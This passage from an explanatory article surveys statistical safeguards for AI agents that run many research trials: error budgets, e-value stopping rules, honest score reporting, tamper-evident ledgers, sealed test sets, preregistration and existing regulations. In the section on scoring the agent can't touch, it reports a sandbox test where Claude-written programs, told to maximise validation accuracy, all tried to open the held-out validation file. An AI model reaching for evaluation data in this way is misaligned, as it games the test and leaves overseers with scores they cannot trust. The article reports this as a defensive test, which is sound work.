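where $\alpha$ is the target rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget and $\tau_j$ is the time of discovery $j$. The weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ add up to one and decline, starting at 0.054, 0.012 and 0.010. Each discovery therefore raises the levels of later tests, and the next test benefits most. Sargsyan's example has a target of 0.05, a starting budget of 0.005 and a reward of 0.045.

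| Test | p-value | Level | Discovery | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.0497 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | No | 0.0473 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.0917 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | No | 0.0888 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | No | 0.0879 |

The second idea would have passed an ordinary 5% test. The reward doesn't break the guarantee, because the false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so more true discoveries leave room for more false ones. The expected number of false discoveries is at most the sum of the significance levels used. After two discoveries, that sum is at most $0.005 + 2 \times 0.045 = 0.095$, which is less than 5% of two, or 0.1.

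The method works badly when discoveries are rare. With these settings and no discoveries, the hundredth test would need a p-value below about 0.000002, while the threshold would be 0.0005 under Bonferroni's correction for 100 tests. Statisticians use the term "alpha-death" for running out of budget in this way. The ten changes in the first example would all fail if the agent tested them in order, because even the best p-value, 0.001, is above the first test's threshold of 0.00027.

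In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, ordinary testing had a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD kept it near 1%, well below the 5% target, so it probably missed some true effects that a less strict procedure could have found while still meeting the target.

### E-values and tests that can stop early

Alpha-investing sets how strict each test should be. E-values address the separate problem of when to stop collecting data for one test. A researcher who checks an ordinary p-value after every few questions and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will make false discoveries more than 5% of the time.

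An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% level, the threshold is 20 dollars. Because the limit applies throughout the game, the researcher can check the e-value after every question and stop at any time.

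*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this to agents that modify themselves. Like the REUSE method described earlier, it compares the current and proposed versions only on questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. On each of these questions, it bets half its wealth that the proposed version was right. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, and the agent accepts the change once wealth reaches 20. Seven straight wins give $1.5^7 = 17.1$ and eight give 25.6, so acceptance takes at least eight wins. Each loss takes about 1.7 more wins to offset.

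In the main experiments, each agent was a small language model following written instructions. A second language model proposed one edit to those instructions per round, and the loop scored the edit on 40 questions. ZayxShawn gave the agent one harmful instruction, so that removing it would bring a large gain. Keeping every measured improvement led to about three accepted changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real gain on separate questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions led to the same choices, so the main advantage of betting here was stopping early.

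When no large gain was available and the models' answers varied randomly, keeping every measured improvement led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no real gain. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. The unfiltered changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The damage to the larger models was unclear, and Hu and Tang didn't find such a decline in their preregistered runs.

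PACE can miss smaller gains because, on 40 questions, it requires at least eight more wins than losses, a difference of 20 points of accuracy. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 on average. Accepting every measured improvement achieved all 18 but also let in some false changes.

The size of the bet matters too. Suppose a new version truly wins 60% of the disagreements. Betting half the test's wealth each time tends to shrink that wealth in the long run, and the new version has less than an even chance of acceptance even with unlimited questions. Betting a fifth would work better, but acceptance would take about 150 disagreements on average.

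PACE's 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 200 useless changes could still accept ten. ZayxShawn tried adding a correction for the whole stream of tests, but at a 1% level the corrected test missed the large gain entirely.

### What goes wrong when an agent reuses data

These guarantees assume that a worthless candidate has no advantage on the data used to test it. Reusing that data can break this assumption in several ways.

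If an agent writes a change after seeing its mistakes on the selection set, the new version can win most disagreements on those questions without being better in general, so the gambler's bets are no longer fair. Lock-in works against challengers instead, because they have to beat a lucky score. Hu and Tang point out that a loop also loses the guarantee if it picks the best of several candidates before testing it.

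Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *e-GAI* that the guarantee of standard alpha-investing also requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent, which is rare in practice. Their e-value method allows more kinds of dependence, but it does not add to the budget after a discovery, because one false discovery may make others more likely. Some related methods allow any dependence, so they can handle many hypotheses tested on one data set, provided the researcher chose the hypotheses without looking at those data. If an agent notices a pattern in a set of questions and tests it on the same set, the e-value can average more than 1 even when the pattern is pure chance.

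Sargsyan avoids reuse by giving each hypothesis its own part of the validation data. When data are limited, these smaller samples make the estimates less precise. Dividing 10,000 examples among 100 hypotheses leaves 100 for each, which makes the standard error ten times as large. REUSE tests every hypothesis on the same data but requires more evidence as the number of possible histories grows.

Fresh data are easier to get when the research subject is a language model, because researchers can ask it more questions. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for patterns in other models' behavior. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Madras and colleagues reserved half of the questions for testing and applied e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values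 that remains valid under any dependence among them. This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Part of that loss probably came from searching with only half the questions.

Converting p-values into e-values, as Madras and colleagues do, loses statistical power. One standard conversion turns a p-value $p$ into $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so 0.001 becomes 15.8, below the 20 needed for a single test at 5%. To keep $k$ of $K$ results, e-BH requires $k$ times the $k$-th largest e-value to be at least $K/\alpha$. For the ten changes in the first example, that threshold is 200 and the highest product is 15.8, so e-BH would keep none of them. Tests built on e-values from the start, such as PACE, avoid this loss.

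### Reporting a score after an adaptive search

Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve whole runs in Hu and Tang's experiments, and even a search with a good rule still needs an honest final score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN for searches over instructions or programs:

1. End the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
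2. Take a separate set of questions that the search never used.
3. Split these questions at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
5. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
6. Repeat with several splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
7. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for each question's effect on both the scores and the weights.

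SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models and two search programs. The usual method, reporting the highest score on the shortlist, overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. Of 176 judgments about whether the search had improved on the default instructions, 109 were correct using the highest score and 167 were correct using SIREN.

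This comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. At the main setting, a candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate may score above it partly because it really is better. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix estimation error with differences between the reporting rules. Near-equal weights do make the confidence intervals more reliable. In a simulation with closely matched candidates, 95% confidence intervals covered the true value at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights, but only 89.8% of the time when the method always chose the single best candidate.

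SIREN's guarantee also stops holding if the researcher looks at the result and then resumes the search, because the separate questions become part of the selection set. A researcher who plans to deploy only the winner can score just the winner on the separate questions instead, but that score won't show how well the search would do if repeated.

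## Which safeguards could be required of a research pipeline

A careful team can adopt any of these corrections voluntarily, but a conference, customer or regulator that wants to require one needs a way to check that the team applied it. The table compares seven possible requirements.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
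| Complete search ledger | Hidden trials | Leaks, and tries made outside the system | Small | Compare it with fingerprints filed earlier and with the computing bill |
| Scoring outside the agent's reach | Training on the answers, invented scores | Selection luck | Some engineering | Try to read the answers from the agent's workspace |
| Sealed set, used once | An inflated final score | Leaks that affect every set | Data the search can't use | Read the custodian's access log |
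| Small audit set | Inflated progress reports | Large random error | A few extra evaluations | Rescore the stored versions |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Choosing the test after seeing the results | Filing many plans and reporting one | Less freedom to adapt | Compare the dated plan with the report |
| Repeated runs | Lucky random seeds | Luck in the selection set | Extra computing | Run the code again |
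| Replication | Results that depend on one agent or data set | Faults the two studies share | Up to a second project | Read the second team's results |

### A ledger that outsiders can trust

An agent or its user can leave failures out of a log. Gencay prevents this by letting his agent get scores only from one evaluation program, which logs every candidate itself.

The log's owner could still edit it later. In Zhang's ledger, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short string of characters computed from that entry's full contents. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match and the system stops. The owner could get around this by recomputing all the later hashes, or by discarding the ledger and starting again. Preventing this requires sending an outsider one hash before the first trial and others during the run. The hashes reveal nothing about the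 research.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, a system that keeps such a record as it turns a written request for a trading strategy into tested code. It stores what the language model saw at each stage, the result of each tool call, every decision to continue or go back, and every output, including those that failed a check. QuantHarness completed 88 of 97 test tasks, compared with 72 to 82 for the other systems. The systems differ in many ways, so the records may not have helped, but keeping them evidently didn't prevent QuantHarness from completing the most tasks.

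### Scoring the agent can't touch

One way to protect the scoring is to stop the agent from writing code. An earlier version of Zhang's system let the language model write programs, which had to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to other files. The model could still write code that the evaluator wasn't designed to handle. In the current version, the model only fills in a form. But nobody can test an idea the form doesn't cover until a person extends the trusted code. An agent whose job is to rewrite a training script has to write code, so it still needs a sandbox.

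Sargsyan tested a sandbox with programs written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts gave the exact location of the validation file. With ordinary instructions, none of the programs tried to open it. A second prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find. Every working program then tried to open the file. These attempts all succeeded without the sandbox, but all failed inside it because the file didn't exist in the part of the system visible to the programs. Sargsyan ran 50 programs for each prompt and data set, and detected each attempt by monitoring the operating system.

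An inspector could repeat this test in an afternoon, so the sandbox is one of the easiest safeguards to check. But a sandbox can't hide public data. One of Sargsyan's two data sets comes with a common software library, so a program could have rebuilt the answers without opening the file, though none did.

### An error budget that the software enforces

Sargsyan also built the alpha-investing budget into the software, so that a test can't run without being charged to it. All tests go through one function:

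1. It loads the current budget and the list of past discoveries.
2. It runs the experiment, which returns a p-value.
3. It computes the significance level from the stored record, decides whether the result is a discovery, and updates the budget.
4. It checks that the new record follows directly from the old one, and stops the run if it doesn't.

The programming language rejects any program that tests a hypothesis without updating the budget, before it runs. The language model writes only the code that tries to improve the classifier. A fixed program then loads separate validation data for that hypothesis and runs the statistical test.

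In the simulation described earlier, the budget lowered the share of real effects detected from 64% to 29%. Sargsyan then tried the system on a small wine data set, with five ideas for improving a classifier. The table shows three of them.

| Idea | p-value, cross-validated t-test | p-value, permutation test on separate data | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the measurements | 0.00004 | 0.250 | 0.00029 |
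| Tune the penalty on complex models | 0.00006 | 1.000 | 0.00025 |
| Drop unhelpful measurements | 0.00009 | 0.125 | 0.00017 |

The t-test treats 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent, which makes weak evidence look strong. In a separate check where the models did not really differ, its false-positive rate was 37% at the 5% level. The permutation test compares the two models' errors on each example, then randomly swaps the models' labels many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Its false-positive rate was 4.9%. With the t-test, the system would have reported three discoveries even though it correctly counted every test against the error budget. A rule that requires an error budget must therefore also specify a valid test.

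The wine data were too small to show whether the valid test can detect real improvements. If the test only compares right and wrong answers, reaching a significance level of 0.00029 takes at least 12 examples on which the models disagree, all in the new model's favor. On a larger artificial data set, with about 720 validation examples per idea, the system accepted all three real improvements and rejected both useless changes.

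The main program doesn't use the sandbox yet, so the wine experiment relied on passing the right files to the model's code. The system also can't detect when an agent chooses a weak baseline to make its changes look good. And a user can rerun everything with a fresh budget, which is another reason to file a fingerprint with an outsider first.

### Sealed sets and audit sets

Someone outside the search has to hold a sealed test set and use it only once. QuantHarness applies a rule like Zhang's one-use holdout to its optional search for better strategies. It scores the chosen strategy once on a final period and doesn't return the result to the search.

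A pipeline can score an audit set repeatedly during the search, as long as the results don't affect the search. This suits an agent that runs for months and has to report its progress, although a small audit like Hu and Tang's is noisy. But if a manager restarts the agent because of a poor audit result, the audit set becomes part of the selection set. The access log should show who saw each result and what they changed afterwards.

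### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

Preregistration means filing a dated plan of the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of preregistration in which an agent can keep improving its analysis as data arrive.

The experiments used records from real databases, such as product reviews and beer ratings, and randomly assigned a treatment that did nothing. Eleven language models each analyzed 240 such experiments. In each one, the model had ten rounds to write programs that adjust for people's past behavior, since one group may contain more heavy buyers by chance. After each round, the model saw the estimated effect and its p-value. At the end, it told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant.

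In one condition, every program analyzed the complete data, and the model chose which analysis to report. In the other, the data came in ten batches, and the model had to lock its program before seeing each batch. It could use that batch's results only to improve the program for later batches. He and colleagues call this rule Lock Before Reveal.

| Method | False positives, range across models | All models together |
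|---|---|---|
| Search on the complete data | 9.6% to 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Program fixed before each batch | 5.4% to 7.9% | 6.8% |
| First program only, no search | – | 7.5% |

He and colleagues also took the programs written under the lock, ran them all on the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The lower rate had therefore come from fixing each program in advance, not from better programs.

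Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate here was much lower because the programs analyzed the same outcomes and their results mostly agreed.

Even without a search, the error rate was 7.5% instead of the expected 5%. With 240 experiments, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance, especially if all the models analyzed the same random assignments. A larger check, with 2,000 new assignments for each of two models' programs, found error rates of 5.0% and 5.1% under the lock.

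The lock works because a fixed program can't favor either group in data it hasn't seen. If a coin flip assigns each person, He and colleagues' score for one person is

$$\psi = (\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0) + 2A(Y-\hat\mu_1) - 2(1-A)(Y-\hat\mu_0),$$

where $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, $Y$ is the actual outcome, and $A$ is 1 for a treated person and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program predicts that a customer will spend \$10 with the treatment and \$8 without it, when the true amounts are \$13 and \$9. If the coin assigns treatment, the score is $2 + 2 \times 3 = 8$. If it doesn't, the score is $2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. The average of the two is 4, which is the true effect, although both predictions were wrong. Better predictions only make the scores vary less. But if the analyst picks the program after seeing the assignments and outcomes, the errors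 no longer have to cancel.

In a second set of experiments, with twelve models and a real effect, He and colleagues measured precision. The locked search made confidence intervals 13% to 17% narrower than no adjustment did. The usual safe method, which here set aside three of the ten batches only for searching, made them 2% to 7% wider. Most of the locked search's benefit came from the first program, which alone narrowed the intervals by about 11%. The later search added as much precision as collecting about 10% more data would.

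This method doesn't transfer directly to an agent that searches for a better model. In He and colleagues' experiments, the estimated quantity stays the same when the program changes. A research agent's candidates each have a different true accuracy, so averaging their scores over ten batches would measure the search as a whole rather than the final model. The plan can still fix the metric, the baseline, the number of trials and the rule for picking a winner.

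Preregistration is also easy to fake when experiments take little effort, because a researcher can run the whole study first and file the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to prevent this in studies that use a language model to label or analyze data. The researcher files the procedure and a list of eligible future models, then runs the final analysis on the first of these to come out, which nobody can have tried beforehand. On four of the six models released after they filed their own plan, at least one way of running the analysis still gave a p-hacked result. Someone could therefore file many plans and report only the one that worked, so Thomas et al. also propose a public registry of all such plans.

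### Repeating and replicating

Rerunning the winning program guards against a lucky random seed. Repeating the whole search also shows how much its results vary. Suppose three searches improve accuracy on sealed data by 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 points. A fair report gives the average, 2.5 points, instead of the best. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −1.2 to 6.2 points, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A rule that requires three runs but not this interval could make a result look more certain than it is.

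A fresh agent can also try to rebuild the winning solution from a short description, as Bertran and colleagues' reproducers did. Choosing the highest score favors lucky results, though, and a rebuild can miss a few points of luck. Testing the solution on a new data set would reveal that luck, but collecting one is often the most expensive safeguard.

### What the law requires

US financial regulators already restrict how firms present backtests. The marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows investment advisers to advertise hypothetical performance, which includes backtests, only under certain conditions. The legal text *Marketing and Advertising* explains that advisers must give recipients enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions and risks. They must also have procedures to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience. The law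 firm Troutman Pepper (2022) advises them to match the depth and style of the explanation to that audience.

None of these conditions mentions the number of strategies tried. The rule doesn't specify whether "criteria" includes how the adviser chose the strategy, though one could argue that it does. In *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), which explains the rule, the SEC recognizes that an adviser can state facts while leaving out the context an investor needs to judge them. An adviser who presents a backtest without the number of trials is doing this.

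Regulators still enforce the rule. Most enforcement actions have involved hypothetical performance, according to the Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. SEC staff added two answers to their guidance in January 2026, but Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) shows that these concern fees and disqualifications, not backtests.

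For futures and other derivatives, Rule 4.41(b) of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires a prominent warning next to simulated results, with standard wording that simulated trading programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight". The warning is the same whether the adviser tested one rule or ten thousand, so readers can't use it to distinguish the two cases. Section 4.41 was still in the federal code in June 2026 (eCFR, *Commodity Pool Operators and Commodity Trading Advisors*). An August 2026 proposal to amend that part of the code concerns exemptions from registration (Sidley, *CFTC Proposes to Codify Commodity Pool Operator Registration Relief*, 2026).

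Banks have guidance instead of a binding rule. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing models on data from outside the sample and from later periods, keeping adequate documentation, and having independent experts challenge the results. It doesn't call for disclosing how many models the developers tried. Under the guidance, supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

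The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly. It still covers ordinary statistical models, so it seems to apply to a credit model that an agent found but not to the agent itself. In July 2026, the agencies were still planning to request information about banks' use of such AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

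### What conferences and competitions require

Some conferences come closer to asking for the number of trials. By 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, used a checklist that asked authors whether their paper states how many values they tried for each hyperparameter. Authors could answer no, and even the number of values doesn't give the number of trials. Four values for each of five hyperparameters could mean 20 trials if each was tuned separately, or 1,024 if every combination was tried. NeurIPS, another large conference, used its checklist to ask about error bars and whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts.

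Policies on AI-run research have mostly concerned disclosure and responsibility. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the content. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, had authors state how much of the work the AI did at each stage. Neither conference required authors to report the number of trials.

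Kaggle's private leaderboard is an example of a sealed set. Competitors usually choose two submissions for the final ranking. The site shows how many submissions each team made, but not how many models the team tested on its own computers. When thousands of teams compete, even the winning private score is partly luck, because it is the highest of many scores.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Prime Intellect's agents entered, contestants train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. As of 2025, the main rules required enough repeated runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss was no higher than 3.28. This guards against a single entry passing because of a lucky seed, but if an agent tests 500 programs whose true average is exactly 3.28, about five will pass by chance.

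| Rule | Status | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| SEC marketing rule | Law | Not required |
| CFTC Rule 4.41(b) | Law | Not required |
| US bank guidance on models | Official guidance, not enforceable | Not requested |
| AAAI checklist | Conference form | Values tried per setting, but authors can answer no |
| NeurIPS checklist | Conference form | Not requested, only whether there was extra computing |
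| Kaggle's private leaderboard | Competition rule | The site counts submissions only |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Competition rule | Not required |
| Preregistration of AI experiments | Proposal | The plan could set a limit |

None of these rules requires a full count of trials, but several researchers have proposed going further. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists choices that researchers can exploit when AI agents replace human subjects, such as which model to use, how to word the prompt and what to change after a disappointing result. She offers a preregistration template and wants conferences, journals and funders to make the practice standard. Luo and colleagues call for logs and code with every AI-generated paper, which would let reviewers count the trials themselves.

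### A minimum standard for a run of 500 trials

Suppose a company has an agent edit a program that sorts customer messages. Each trial trains the program for five minutes, so 500 trials take about 42 hours on one GPU. Besides the training data, the company has 15,000 labeled messages, which it divides at random.

| Data | Who holds it | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The agent | Everything |
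| Selection set, 5,000 messages | A scoring program outside the agent's sandbox | One score per trial |
| Sealed set, 10,000 messages | A custodian outside the team | Nothing |

**Before the first trial**, the team writes down the metric, the baseline program, the limit of 500 trials and the rule for choosing the winner. It also lists any earlier searches that used the same selection set, then sends the custodian a fingerprint of this plan.

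**During the run**, the scoring program records every score it gives out. Each ledger entry holds the time, the exact code, the version it came from, the random seed, the score and whether the agent kept the change. Crashes get an entry too. A script that tests 20 settings uses up 20 trials, one for each score. The team records every restart and every change to the agent's instructions. The custodian receives a new fingerprint after every 50 trials.

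**After the last trial**, the team applies its rule and can't change the winner. It trains the winner and the baseline again with five new seeds each and sends the ten resulting models to the custodian, who scores them all once. The extra training adds 2% to the computing. The team then publishes the winning code, the plan, the ledger and a summary like this one:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials and crashes | 500 trials, 41 crashes |
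| Earlier searches on the selection set | None |
| Gain over the baseline, selection set | 3.0 points |
| Gain over the baseline, sealed set | 2.4 points (95% interval 1.9 to 2.9) |
| Luck expected if all 500 programs were equally good | 0.5 to 1.7 points |
| Departures from the plan | Instructions rewritten after trial 212 |
| Earlier uses of the sealed set | None |
| Computing used | 44 GPU-hours |

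The expected luck comes from the calculation in the first section. At 80% accuracy, one score on 5,000 messages has a standard error of 0.57 points, and the best score among 500 equally good programs is on average 3.04 standard errors too high. The expected luck is therefore 1.7 points if the programs' errors are independent and 0.5 points if their correlation is 0.9.

The gain on the sealed test set needs no correction for the 500 trials, but its confidence interval includes two sources of error. The choice of messages adds a standard error of 0.18 points if the two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Variation between seeds adds 0.19 points if accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and each program's result is averaged over five. The combined standard error is 0.26 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about half a point either side of the gain.

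A smaller company could seal 1,000 messages instead of 10,000. The interval would then be about 1.2 points either way, still narrow enough to show that a gain of 2.4 points is real. With only 100 messages, it would be about 3.5 points either way, and the company couldn't rule out that the new program is no better.

An outsider can check most of this without repeating the search. The fingerprints show whether anyone rewrote the ledger, and the computing bill shows whether it is roughly complete. A bill for 120 GPU-hours would suggest that the team left a second search out of the ledger. The custodian's count of earlier uses matters because a company could run the whole procedure 20 times and publish only the best result. If all 20 winners were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about half a point better than it is.

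The sealed score can't reveal a leak that affects all the data. For example, the messages might contain a code that staff add only after sorting them. Someone who knows the data therefore has to read the winning program. The standard doesn't require an error budget because the team makes only one claim, but a team that reports every kept change as a separate discovery would need one.

An agent that searches for trading rules can follow the same steps, but its sealed test set has to be future prices. For 500 independent rules and five years of data, the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 1.36. After two more years, the standard error of the selected rule's Sharpe ratio on the new data is still about 0.7, too large to confirm a true ratio of 0.5. Until enough data exist, the team would have to report the deflated score and call the rule unconfirmed.
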